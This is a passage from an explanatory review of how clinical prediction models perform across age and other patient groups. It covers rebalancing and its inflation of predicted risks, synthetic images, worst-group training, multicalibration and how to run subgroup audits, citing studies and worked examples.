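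Afrose and colleagues then applied each group's model to other groups, for three racial groups and three age groups in each of four tasks. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the group's own model had the highest recall. Each comparison involved four models, so about six would be expected by chance. One exception was for breast cancer patients aged 90 and over. Nearly 60% of them died within five years, so duplicating deaths increased the imbalance.

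No independent team appears to have published a test of DP. Later research on class imbalance gives reason to ask how much of its gain comes from raising predictions rather than improving them.

### Why duplication inflates predicted risks

Take the 1,000 child records from the invented example. Hospitals admitted 22 of the children and did not admit 978, so balancing the two classes means counting each admission 978/22 = 44.5 times. Duplication multiplies the odds of admission by the same factor *k* for every kind of child:

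$$\frac{p_{dup}}{1-p_{dup}}=k\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A feverish child has a true risk of 4%, or odds of 0.042. Multiplying the odds by 44.5 gives 1.85, or a risk of 65%. A child without fever goes from 1% to 31%. A clinic with a 20% threshold would flag all 1,000 children. Undersampling non-admitted children has the same effect, where *k* is one divided by the share of them that the developer keeps.

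Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{p_{dup}}{p_{dup}+k\,(1-p_{dup})}$$

With *p*<sub>dup</sub> = 0.65 and *k* = 44.5, this gives 4%. In a logistic regression, the correction is equivalent to subtracting ln *k*, here 3.79, from the intercept. It doesn't change how the model ranks the children by risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this on simulated patients. They varied the base rate, number of predictors and training set size over 24 scenarios, and simulated each 2,000 times. They trained logistic regressions on the original records and on records balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. For the models trained on balanced records, the calibration intercept, which should be 0, was close to the value from the odds formula, −ln((1 − base rate)/base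 rate).

| Base rate | Intercept expected from the odds formula | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it by discarding many records.

Their example with real data was a model of ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced model detected only about 30% of the cancers, the kind of result that leads developers to rebalance. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the base rate in the training data, worked as well as balancing. With either method, the models detected 69% to 75% of the cancers and correctly ruled out cancer in 74% to 78% of the other women.

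The balanced models were also worse guides to treatment. The team measured this with net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the true positives after weighting them by the threshold *t*:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{1}{N}\left(TP-\frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right)$$

At thresholds of 30% or higher, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so a clinic would have done better to refer nobody.

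Recalibrating the intercept on the original records almost completely corrected the simulated models. The exception was undersampling with a 1% base rate, 2,500 patients and 24 predictors, which left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without, too few for ordinary logistic regression to reach a stable fit.

Those simulations covered only logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended them to more flexible methods such as random forests and boosted trees. In every scenario, models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well as models trained with it. Balancing again inflated the predicted risks, and recalibration did not always correct this. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* summarizes a study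 by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling improved how some algorithms ranked patients, but often produced models that predicted too many events.

The ovarian cancer result also suggests why ordinary reweighting changed so little in Afrose and colleagues' breast cancer models. The researchers calibrated each model and tuned its threshold after training, which would remove most of the effect of applying the same weight to all deaths.

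DP's duplicates all belong to one small group, so isotonic regression on the whole validation set, which mostly reflects the majority, may leave that group's risks inflated. Suppose a model with age, fever and age-by-fever terms is trained with each child admission counted 20 times, the most that DP allows. A feverish child would get a predicted risk of 45%, and a child without fever 17%. At a 20% threshold, the false negative rate among children would fall from 100% to 27%. But an unaltered model with a 3% threshold would flag the same 400 children, and their parents would be told the correct risk of 4% instead of 45%.

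How far this applies to the real results is uncertain. DP selects its final model partly by how well it ranks patients within the group, and better ranking would be a real gain. Lower thresholds for small groups are also hard to set, as Afrose and colleagues found. But DP has the same problem, because it chooses among the candidate models using the same few validation patients.

### Synthetic X-rays of younger patients

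Duplicating records adds no new information, and SMOTE only interpolates between patients. Image generators are a more ambitious way to enlarge an age group. In *Denoising diffusion model for increased performance of detecting structural heart disease*, Streiffer, Levin and colleagues (2024) tried to improve a network that detects two heart conditions on chest X-rays, a severely thickened left ventricle wall and an enlarged left ventricle. They used a public collection of 64,277 X-rays from 22,220 patients, each paired with heart measurements from an ultrasound scan.

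The team used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic image through 1,000 small steps. They trained it to produce an X-ray for a given age, sex and set of heart measurements, so they could choose the patient mix of the synthetic set. In the real collection, 38% of patients were under 60 and 8.6% of images showed a thickened heart wall, compared with 58% and 39% in the synthetic set.

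They then trained networks on different mixtures and tested all of them on real patients who had no part in the training.

| Training data | AUROC for either heart condition |
|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.78 |
| Synthetic X-rays | 0.75 |
| Real and all synthetic X-rays | 0.79 |
| Real X-rays and synthetic X-rays of sick patients | 0.80 |

The best mixture used only the synthetic patients with a heart condition, 71% of whom were under 60. It raised the AUROC by 3.7% for patients under 60, from about 0.83 to 0.86. The AUROC rose by 1.5% for those in their sixties and 1.4% for those in their seventies, but fell by 1.5% for patients aged 80 to 90. The overall gain, from 0.78 to 0.80, is modest, and the confidence intervals overlap.

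On 315 X-rays from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, the networks with and without the synthetic patients both scored 0.84. Streiffer and colleagues suggest that this group was too small to show a difference, or that its patients were too old to benefit from images of younger people. No radiologist checked the synthetic images. Adding sick patients who are mostly under 60 also raises the disease rate in the training data, especially among the young. It follows from the odds formula that the network's probabilities would need recalibrating by age before a doctor could use them.

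A chest X-ray method from January 2026 goes in the opposite direction and tries to hide age. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, edit X-rays so that a network can't easily recognise the patient's sex or whether the patient is 60 or older. The editing network minimises

$$L=100\,L_{rec}+10\,L_{cls}+L_{adv}$$

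The *L*<sub>rec</sub> term penalises changes to the image, *L*<sub>cls</sub> penalises an image that doesn't match the requested age or sex, and *L*<sub>adv</sub> penalises an image that another network can recognise as edited. The developer sets the strength of the edit between 0 (no edit) and 1 (a reversal of the attribute), and 0.5 should make the attribute neutral.

One study compared an image editor with several methods, including age-aware sampling, on the 112,120 images of the NIH collection, 24% of which show people aged 60 or over. Age-aware sampling uses images of older women more often during training because they are the smallest of the four groups by age and sex. With the editor at strength 0.5, another network's AUROC for recognising a patient's sex fell to about 0.80, some ten points lower than with an earlier editor. The average AUROC for 15 findings stayed within five points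 of its value on unedited images, and the worst-off group's stayed near 0.70.

A loss of up to five points is substantial, and hiding age makes sense only where age is a shortcut, as in Maleki and colleagues' mixture of sick children and healthy adults. In the nursing home example, hiding age would bring back the fever-only model and its tenfold error.

### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach changes what counts as a good model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all records with the average loss of the group for which the model does worst:

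$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, group DRO training keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so a group's weight depends on how hard its outcomes are to predict, not on its size. In the invented example, the fever-only model has an average log loss of 0.307 for children and 0.443 for residents. The residents' loss is higher because half of those with a fever go to hospital and no model could predict which half. Group DRO would therefore fit the residents alone, and a feverish child's predicted risk would rise from 41.6% to 50%, further from the true 4%.

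Results on real patient records have been mostly disappointing. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, tested group DRO and several alternatives on hospital and intensive care records. With few exceptions, none did better for each group of patients than ordinary training on the whole dataset. They concluded that improving predictions for a group may require more patients or better measurements.

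Counting a group's missed patients instead of measuring its loss avoids part of the problem with noisy groups. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Their data covered 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department in Boston (mean age 53) and 22,222 to a children's hospital in the same city (mean age 8). They trained separate models for each site instead of pooling the data. Within each site, they grouped patients by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, not by age.

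Their training method looks for models that do well on two goals together, a low value of the highest false negative rate in any group and a high balanced accuracy overall:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big(\max_g\,FNR_g(\theta),\;\;1-\text{balanced accuracy}(\theta)\Big)$$

This avoids a flaw of methods that only equalize error rates, which a model can do by getting worse for the groups on which it performed well. Over 100 random splits of the data, the false negative rate averaged across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% in the adult department and from 10.8% to 10.2% in the children's hospital. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.01, but the area under the precision-recall curve at the children's hospital fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

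The same study tested multicalibration, which adjusts a finished model. It sorts each group's patients into bands of predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the observed rate. It shifts the predictions wherever the two differ by more than one percentage point, and repeats this until no such difference remains. It skips groups with less than 0.1% of the patients. The average gap between predicted and observed rates within groups fell from 8.3 to 6.5 percentage points for adults and from 11.1 to 8.0 for children. Adjusting for race and gender one at a time reduced the gap less, to 7.4 points for adults and 8.6 for children.

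These gains depend on admission being a fair measure of need. In the adult department, 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. If some of that difference reflects how the hospital treated patients rather than how ill they were, a model that catches the same share of past admissions in every group reproduces it.

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to recognise covid-19 in patients arriving at British emergency departments. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Here the action was a diagnosis, and they designed the reward to discourage errors that depended on the hospital or, in a separate experiment, on the patient's ethnicity. They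 did not divide patients by age. The method made error rates more equal than standard training did while still screening well, and they confirmed this at three other hospitals.

Equal error rates are a sensible aim for two hospitals with similar patients. But the two German hospitals differed twelvefold in their rate of falls, so even a perfect model would probably have unequal error rates there. Forcing the error rates to match could make the model's predicted risks less accurate at one or both hospitals.

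### Equal certainty across ages and sexes

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) reported on a training method that narrows differences in missed diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* and as a preprint, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025). It used models that match an image to a written description, such as "a dermoscopic image showing a benign melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole).

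The method, called CMAC-MMD, is meant to make the model equally sure of the right answer in every group. For each image *i*, it calculates how much better the image matches its correct description than the best wrong one:

$$a_i=S_{ii}-\max_{j\neq i}S_{ij}$$

A score near zero means that the model can barely decide. The method then compares the distribution of scores $A_g$ in one group with $A_h$ in another, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

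$$\text{MMD}^2(A_g,A_h)=\overline{k(a,a')}_{g,g}+\overline{k(a,a')}_{h,h}-2\,\overline{k(a,a')}_{g,h}$$

Here *k* is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two very different ones, and each bar is an average over pairs of patients. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training minimises the usual matching loss plus λ times the average of this quantity over all pairs of groups, so λ sets the weight on equality. The model needs patients' ages and sexes only during training.

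| | Groups | Gap in detection rate: standard training | Gap: CMAC-MMD | AUROC: standard training | AUROC: CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,015 skin images | Three age bands by sex | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 eye images (glaucoma) | Two age bands by sex and race | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

These are large improvements for skin disease and smaller ones for glaucoma. Even after the correction, one group's detection rate was 26 percentage points below another's (the gap of 0.26). The groups combine age with other characteristics, so the figures do not show how much of the gap was between age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups is also sensitive to small numbers of cases, and a test set of 1,989 skin images probably contains few malignant growths in people under 40.

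Equal certainty across ages is a questionable goal when an outcome is harder to predict at some ages. In the nursing home example, a good model should predict a risk of hospital admission near zero for a child without fever and near 50% for a feverish resident. Making the two predictions equally certain would misstate at least one risk. The goal is more reasonable for skin growths, if the picture shows the diagnosis about equally clearly at any age.

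A smaller gap between groups is of little use if the model barely works. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the largest difference in accuracy between demographic groups to the training loss of a similar model. One version reduced the differences by 69%, but its overall accuracy was 53.15%, close to the 50% expected in every group from tossing a coin.

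### Separate models that share records

Training a separate model for each age group lets each model fit that group's own pattern, but leaves very little data for the smallest group's model. Afrose and colleagues found that a model trained only on a small group's records did worse than the pooled model on almost every measure. The joint fairness model of Do and colleagues, whose formula appeared with the nursing home example, is a compromise that gives each group its own coefficients but pulls them towards those of the other groups.

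One study tested its method on 11,594 covid-19 patients aged 50 or over at a New York hospital system, predicting death from their pre-infection records. It compared the method with separate models, a pooled model, and a pooled model with a penalty for unequal error rates.

| AUROC | 50–64 | 65–74 | 75–84 | 85 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,905 | 2,946 | 1,814 | 929 |
| Died | 4.4% | 11.2% | 19.0% | 33.1% |
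| Separate models | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.649 |
| Pooled model | 0.855 | 0.786 | 0.735 | 0.659 |
| Pooled model with fairness penalty | 0.847 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.660 |
| Joint fairness model | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.672 |

The separate models did worst at every age, even in the largest group. That group had the fewest deaths, about 260, compared with about 310 among patients aged 85 or over, so the number of patients is a poor guide to which age group lacks data. The joint model scored 0.013 higher than the pooled model in the oldest group, 0.001 and 0.005 higher in the two middle groups, and 0.003 lower at ages 50 to 64. Each test set had about 280 of the oldest patients, so the 0.013 difference could easily be chance.

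No method did much to reduce the fall in AUROC with age, from about 0.85 to 0.67. Many of the oldest patients may have had similar records and similarly high risks, which would make them hard to rank.

In the joint model, a higher body mass index was associated with a higher risk of death below age 75, but this association was weaker or reversed in the oldest groups. Dementia raised the risk by a similar amount at all ages. A separate model for patients aged 50 to 64 could not detect the effect of dementia, because only 0.6% of them had it.

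Do and colleagues tested this compromise in simulations with a large group of 500 patients and a small group of 200, varying how many predictors the groups shared. When the groups shared most predictors, the joint model did about as well as the pooled one. When they shared few, the joint model matched the separate models, while the pooled model did worse in both groups. The team also increased the small group from 50 patients to 300. This made the pooled model's predictions for the large group worse, because the two groups had to share one set of coefficients, but it did not worsen the joint model's predictions.

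Fine-tuning is a simpler way to share records, and it helped adult imaging models adapt to children. Wang, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction*, applied it to heart disease and dementia, with groups defined by several characteristics at once. They first trained a model on the large groups, then made a copy for each small group and continued training it on that group's records:

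$$\theta_0=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{large groups}}\ell_i(\theta)\qquad\theta_0\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{more training on group }g\;}\;\theta_g$$

The fine-tuned models did better than other fairness methods in all groups, including very small ones. Fine-tuning has no term that keeps $\theta_g$ close to $\theta_0$, so the developer can control how much the group model borrows from the pooled model only through the length and learning rate of the second round of training.

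### Balancing one characteristic and measuring another

All these methods require a definition of the group, and correcting for one definition can make results worse under another. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), Liu, Garg and colleagues predicted dementia a year ahead in two groups of people from Minnesota. They compared richer patients with poorer ones but did not test age groups, and they had matched people with and without dementia by age.

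The researchers measured poverty with an index of each person's housing and with national and state rankings of the neighbourhood. The measures identified different people. Only 12% of those the housing index classed as poor lived in an area that the national ranking classed as poor. The researchers used a version of SMOTE to add artificial poorer patients until the two groups were the same size. They kept the ratio of dementia cases to other patients constant, which avoids the inflated risks described above.

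The table shows how much higher a random forest model's error rate was for poorer patients than for richer ones in the smaller dataset. The error rate is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, and a minus sign means the rate was lower for poorer patients.

| Training data balanced by | Gap by national ranking | Gap by state ranking | Gap by housing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.4% | 30.3% | 8.1% |
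| National ranking | −5.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| State ranking | −30.4% | 3.9% | −2.0% |
| Housing index | 25.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Balancing by a measure always narrowed the gap on that measure, in both datasets and with all four types of model. It usually helped on the other measures too, narrowing the gap in 25 of 32 comparisons. In the other seven, the gap widened. Balancing by the housing index, for example, tripled the gap by national ranking from 8.4% to 25.1%. (The paper's text gives 30.37%, but its table gives 25.13%.)

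Chance may explain some of the extreme figures. Only 129 of the 3,041 people in this dataset were poor by the national ranking, and 35 of these had dementia. A test set with 30% of the patients would include about ten of those cases. The confidence interval for the poorer group's error rate ran from 18% to 49%.

The way developers group other inputs can also change how well a model performs at different ages. Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *From prediction to practice*, predicted kidney and liver problems during chemotherapy at British hospitals. One model used patients' exact ethnicity and drug regimen, and another used broad categories, such as the number of drugs. Overall, the two performed almost identically on 144 patients from a hospital not used in training. The broad version did better for older patients and men, and the detailed one for women and for Indian and Pakistani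 patients. These differences are uncertain because the sample was small, but they were not visible in the overall scores.

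## Checking each site and age group separately

Differences like those between the two chemotherapy models only show up when researchers check each group of patients separately, which they call a subgroup audit. In *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025) audited nine models on the same patients, so their results also show how much an audit's conclusion depends on the measure and the number of patients.

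### Nine models that scored pneumonia on X-rays

The models came from a contest. Each one estimated from a chest X-ray how badly covid-19 had affected a patient's lungs, on a scale from 0 to 24. All nine teams trained their models on the organisers' X-rays of 1,198 patients, and several added other data. The organisers then ran the models on X-rays of 814 other patients, which radiologists had scored on the same scale.

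The contest measured agreement with the radiologists by quadratic-weighted kappa. If the model gives patient *i* the score $m_i$ and the radiologists give $r_i$, then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(m_i-r_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j(m_i-r_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the model's and radiologist's scores for the same patient. The denominator is the same average after pairing each model score with a randomly chosen patient's radiologist score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random pairing. The nine models had kappas between 0.74 and 0.88.

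Kappa depends on how much patients in a group differ from each other as well as on the size of the errors, so a lower kappa in one age group does not always mean larger errors there. For example, if a model is typically off by two points in two groups, kappa is about 0.94 in the group where severity has a standard deviation of six points and about 0.78 in the group where it has a standard deviation of three. In the contest's test set, older patients tended to have more severe disease, so the range of scores probably differed by age.

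Drukker and colleagues compared each group with the largest group of its kind, which for age was the 192 patients aged 50 to 64. They used the bootstrap to check whether a gap in kappa could be due to chance, redrawing the test patients at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and recalculating the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval, and they counted a gap as bias if this interval excluded zero.

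Eight of the nine models, all but the winner, agreed with the radiologists significantly less for patients aged 75 to 84, for those aged 85 and over, or for both. Across all nine models and twelve groups (by age, sex, race and ethnicity), 15 of 108 comparisons were significant. Drukker and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five significant results. But at least eight of the 15 were in the two oldest groups, where chance would produce about one.

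The eight results are not independent, because they all rest on the same 122 patients aged 75 or over and the same radiologists' scores. A few unusual X-rays or doubtful scores could have lowered kappa for every model. Only 33 of the 122 patients were 85 or over.

### When the measures disagree

Drukker and colleagues also turned the scores into a yes-or-no question, with any score above 4 meaning moderate or severe disease. They measured the gap in detection rates between each group and its reference group, and flagged gaps of more than 0.1. A second measure averages the gap in detection rates with the gap in false positive rates, ignoring the signs:

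$$\text{AAOD}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|TPR_i-TPR_j|+|FPR_i-FPR_j|\big)$$

Here *TPR* is the share of ill patients the model detects, and *i* and *j* are the two groups. The cut-off was again 0.1.

| | AUROC | Groups flagged on kappa (of 12) | Groups flagged on detection rate | Groups flagged on both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.95 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Runner-up | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ninth place | 0.90 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

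The winner therefore showed no detectable bias when measured by kappa, but this may not hold for other measures. Scoring a patient 4 instead of 5 barely lowers kappa but turns a moderate case into a mild one, so a model can have a high kappa and still often put patients in the wrong severity category.

Seven of the nine models detected a smaller share of the ill patients among those aged 29 or under, seven among Black patients, and five among those aged 85 or over. On the combined measure, eight models were flagged for patients aged 85 or over, seven for the youngest, and six for those aged 75 to 84, mostly because of more false positives.

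The cut-off of 0.1 is too strict for a group of 33. Suppose 15 of the 33 were ill, and a model detects 85% of ill patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others at every age. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08 on the combined measure. Drukker and colleagues used the median of the bootstrap results, which adds the same noise again and would bring the typical gap to about 0.1. A model that is equally accurate at every age could therefore fail the test about half the time.

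Passing the test does not prove equal treatment either. If Drukker and colleagues had required the whole confidence interval to lie within the permitted range, they could generally have ruled out bias only for ethnicity and for a grouping that combined race and ethnicity, and could not have ruled it out for age.

### An intensive care model and patients over 65

An audit of an intensive care model with far more patients also found worse results for older patients. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, used data from 176,344 intensive care stays to predict deaths. They trained and tested separate models on two databases, MIMIC-IV from Boston and eICU from units across the United States. One task was to predict, 12 hours after admission, whether the patient would die in hospital. The other was to predict, every four hours,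 whether the patient would die within a day.

| AUROC (95% interval) | Under 65 | 65 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, once at 12 hours | 0.887 (0.875–0.905) | 0.856 (0.843–0.867) |
| Boston, every four hours | 0.914 (0.908–0.919) | 0.884 (0.878–0.892) |
| Other units, once at 12 hours | 0.881 (0.873–0.893) | 0.846 (0.834–0.860) |
| Other units, every four hours | 0.904 (0.900–0.907) | 0.837 (0.833–0.842) |

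The intervals for the two age groups do not overlap in any row. Zheng and colleagues call the model's performance stable across ages in their summary but describe an age-related performance bias in their discussion. They suggest older patients have more complex conditions, which makes deaths harder to predict, but they did not test this.

The choice of age bands may explain part of the gap. The younger group spans ages 18 to 64 and the older group only 65 to 80, so age itself should help the model more in ranking patients within the younger group. Comparing 50-to-64-year-olds with 65-to-80-year-olds would be fairer.

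The model was also never tested on patients over 80. Zheng and colleagues left them out because there were too few, so the audit has no results for the patients for whom the pneumonia models did worst.

### Too few records or harder cases

Older patients got worse predictions in both audits, and the remedy depends on the reason. Chen and colleagues distinguish variance, which rises when a group has too few records, from noise, which rises when its cases are harder to predict. Collecting more records of the same kind reduces variance but not noise.

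Two experiments can tell these causes apart.

| Experiment | If there were too few records | If the cases are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more and more records from the group | The gap keeps narrowing | The gap stays about the same |
| Train a model on each group alone, with equally many patients who had the outcome | The groups score about the same | The group still scores lower |

The second experiment needs equal numbers of patients, because a model trained only on a small group will do badly whatever the cause. If the group's own model does better than the pooled model, the fault is instead that pooling forced a compromise between groups.

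Do and colleagues' covid-19 study comes close to the second experiment. Their separate model for patients aged 85 or over was trained on at least as many deaths as the one for ages 50 to 64 but ranked patients much less accurately, which suggests that the older patients' outcomes were harder to predict.

Harder cases probably also explain the age gap in Zheng and colleagues' model. The average age in their data was 59, so patients over 65 cannot have been scarce, and older patients usually die more often. Zheng and colleagues suggest retraining on more diverse data as a possible way to close gaps between groups, but that would do little if the cause is harder cases. Training a model on the older patients alone would be an easy way to check.

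The pneumonia models may have different problems at different ages. About 8% of the training patients were under 30, compared with 18% of the test patients, so a shortage of training records is a plausible reason for the missed cases in that group. For patients over 85, the first problem is that there are too few test records to tell whether the models perform worse.

### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps within one hospital

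Some gaps can be fixed without retraining, because they come from the shared threshold and not from the ranking. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, separated these two faults in 133 models, 117 of which detected findings such as pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each of the 133 models used one threshold for all patients, set in advance to catch 80% of the cases in a validation set.

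For each model, they measured the gap between the best and the worst group on a measure *m*, such as AUROC or the false positive rate:

$$\hat\Delta=\max_j \hat m_j-\min_j \hat m_j$$

The gap between the best and worst groups is almost always above zero, even when the model performs equally well for every group, because each group's measured value is noisy. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients at every age, and an auditor has 22 ill patients in each of four age bands. The measured miss rates in the best and worst bands will still differ by about 20 percentage points on average.

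Lotfinia and colleagues therefore estimated how large a gap chance would produce. They redrew the patients 1,000 times and calculated

$$\Delta^\circ_b=\max_j\,(m^*_{jb}-\hat m_j)-\min_j\,(m^*_{jb}-\hat m_j)$$

where $m^*_{jb}$ is the value for group *j* in redraw *b*. Subtracting each group's actual value removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the noise. A gap is significant if few of the redraws produce one as large. Lotfinia and colleagues also corrected for the number of models tested.

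The table shows how many of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant gap when tested on the X-rays from all hospitals together and when tested within each hospital.

| | AUROC, hospitals together | AUROC, within hospitals | False positive rate, hospitals together | False positive rate, within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four bands) | 101 | 64 | 117 | 116 |
| Race (four groups) | 40 | 0 | 117 | 114 |

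The study's main result is that, within a hospital, the models ranked patients of different races about equally well but raised false alarms at different rates, a difference that changing the threshold can address. For age, more than half of the models still had a significant gap in ranking within hospitals, so changing thresholds would not be enough.

The drop from 101 models to 64 also shows why an audit should look at each site separately. When hospitals differ in both their patients' ages and their X-rays, an apparent gap between age groups can be a gap between hospitals. But part of the drop may come from the smaller sample at each hospital. For race, the within-hospital test could typically detect an AUROC gap only if it was larger than about 0.07.

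Age gaps at the threshold were even larger outside chest X-rays. The median gap in false positive rate between the best and worst age bands was 0.32 across eight models for detecting skin cancer and 0.42 across eight models for detecting glaucoma. None of these models had a significant age gap in AUROC, although some age bands were small.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), the average gap in error rates for a set of image classifiers was also largest by age, at 0.17, compared with 0.07 by race and 0.05 by sex. Age often changes both the disease rate and how a healthy body looks, so larger gaps by age are not surprising.

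### How to run an audit

An audit of a pooled model can follow these steps:

1. Choose the threshold to suit the clinical purpose, and fix it before looking at the results.
2. Choose the age bands in advance too. For each band at each site, count the ill patients the model flagged and missed, and the healthy patients it flagged and left alone.
3. Put an interval around every rate, and publish the counts. If patients have several images or predictions each, redraw whole patients. In Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray models, treating every image as independent would have made the chance gap in the false positive rate look less than half its real size.
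4. In each band at each site, compare the total predicted risk with the number of patients who had the outcome.
5. Where a group does badly, check whether its ranking, its risk level or the threshold is at fault, and run the training experiments if the ranking is.
6. Repeat the audit after the model goes into use, and again whenever the patients, the equipment or the software changes.

Publishing the counts also lets readers try a different comparison group, which reversed the verdict on most older patients at the German university hospital.

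The fever-only model from the nursing home example shows what the resulting table looks like. Each site there has just one age group, and the threshold is 20%. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on *n* patients, the Wilson interval is a common choice because it works for small numbers:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96.

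| | Child care | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Admitted to hospital | 22 | 1,800 |
| Admitted but not flagged | 6 | 900 |
| False negative rate | 27% (13%–48%) | 50% (48%–52%) |
| Flagged | 400 | 1,800 |
| Flagged but not admitted | 384 | 900 |
| False discovery rate | 96% (94%–98%) | 50% (48%–52%) |
| Admissions predicted | 236 | 1,586 |
| Observed ÷ predicted | 0.09 (0.06–0.14) | 1.13 (1.08–1.19) |

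The children's false negative rate is very uncertain because only children admitted to hospital count towards it, and the sample of a thousand children included just 22 admissions. The rate could be as low as 13%, or almost the same as the residents' rate. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 305 admitted children, which at a 2.2% admission rate means records from about 14,000 children.

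The same 22 admissions are enough to show that the model's risk levels are wrong. The model predicted about 236, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The estimate of the false discovery rate is also precise, because the model flagged 400 children. A small group can therefore quickly rule out a model with a large fault, even though it can't show that a model's error rates are acceptable.

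Small groups also make it slow to monitor a model in use. At 22 a year, the child care centres would take about 14 years to collect 305 admissions. Centres with similar children could add up their counts for each age band without sharing any child's records. Adding up counts from places as different as the two German hospitals would hide the problem again.

Audits become harder to interpret once staff act on the model's flags, because staff then prevent some of the outcomes that the audit counts, as nurses did with falls. A drop in the observed rate among flagged patients could mean that the model has started to overestimate risk or that the care is working. Recording what staff did after each flag would help distinguish these explanations.

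Checking many cells also produces false alarms. An audit of five sites, seven age bands and three measures has 105 results, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look bad even if nothing is wrong. Auditors can correct for this, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, or recheck the suspicious cells on new patients, which suits hospitals that audit regularly.

### How often anyone checks

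Published audits of commercial products are uncommon. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology and published the results in June 2026. According to the university's press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products, reported both patient demographics and results for separate groups. Such reporting has not become more common over time.

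The researchers applied the Wilson interval to studies of tuberculosis detection and found that 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small to compare men with women. Splitting patients into five or more age bands leaves far fewer in each group than splitting them by sex, which usually gives two groups of similar size, so the share of datasets too small for an age audit is probably higher.

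The lack of checks is a particular problem for children. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* describes an August 2026 review in which one tool trained on adults detected as few as 19% of tuberculosis cases in children. The reviewers recommend testing tools separately by age and monitoring them once they are in use. They also note that many collections of children's chest X-rays include adult cases, which would make even a test labelled "paediatric" hard to interpret.

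Research on new kinds of medical models has similar gaps. In an interview in lookKIT (2026), the magazine of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Dana Mahr and Nora Weinberger discuss digital twins, computer models of individual patients that doctors could use to try out treatments. More than a third of the 31 digital twin studies they reviewed did not mention sex. They focus on women and non-white patients and give no results by age. Mahr argues that checks for bias should be part of a product's approval and its introduction in hospitals.

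Published audits also seldom involve the models that doctors use. The nine pneumonia models were contest entries, Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on past records, and Lotfinia and colleagues built theirs for the study. None of these audits changed a model in clinical use. Agarwal and colleagues came closest by testing a higher threshold for children in a commercial X-ray tool, a change that a hospital could make without retraining the model.

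### What the rules ask for

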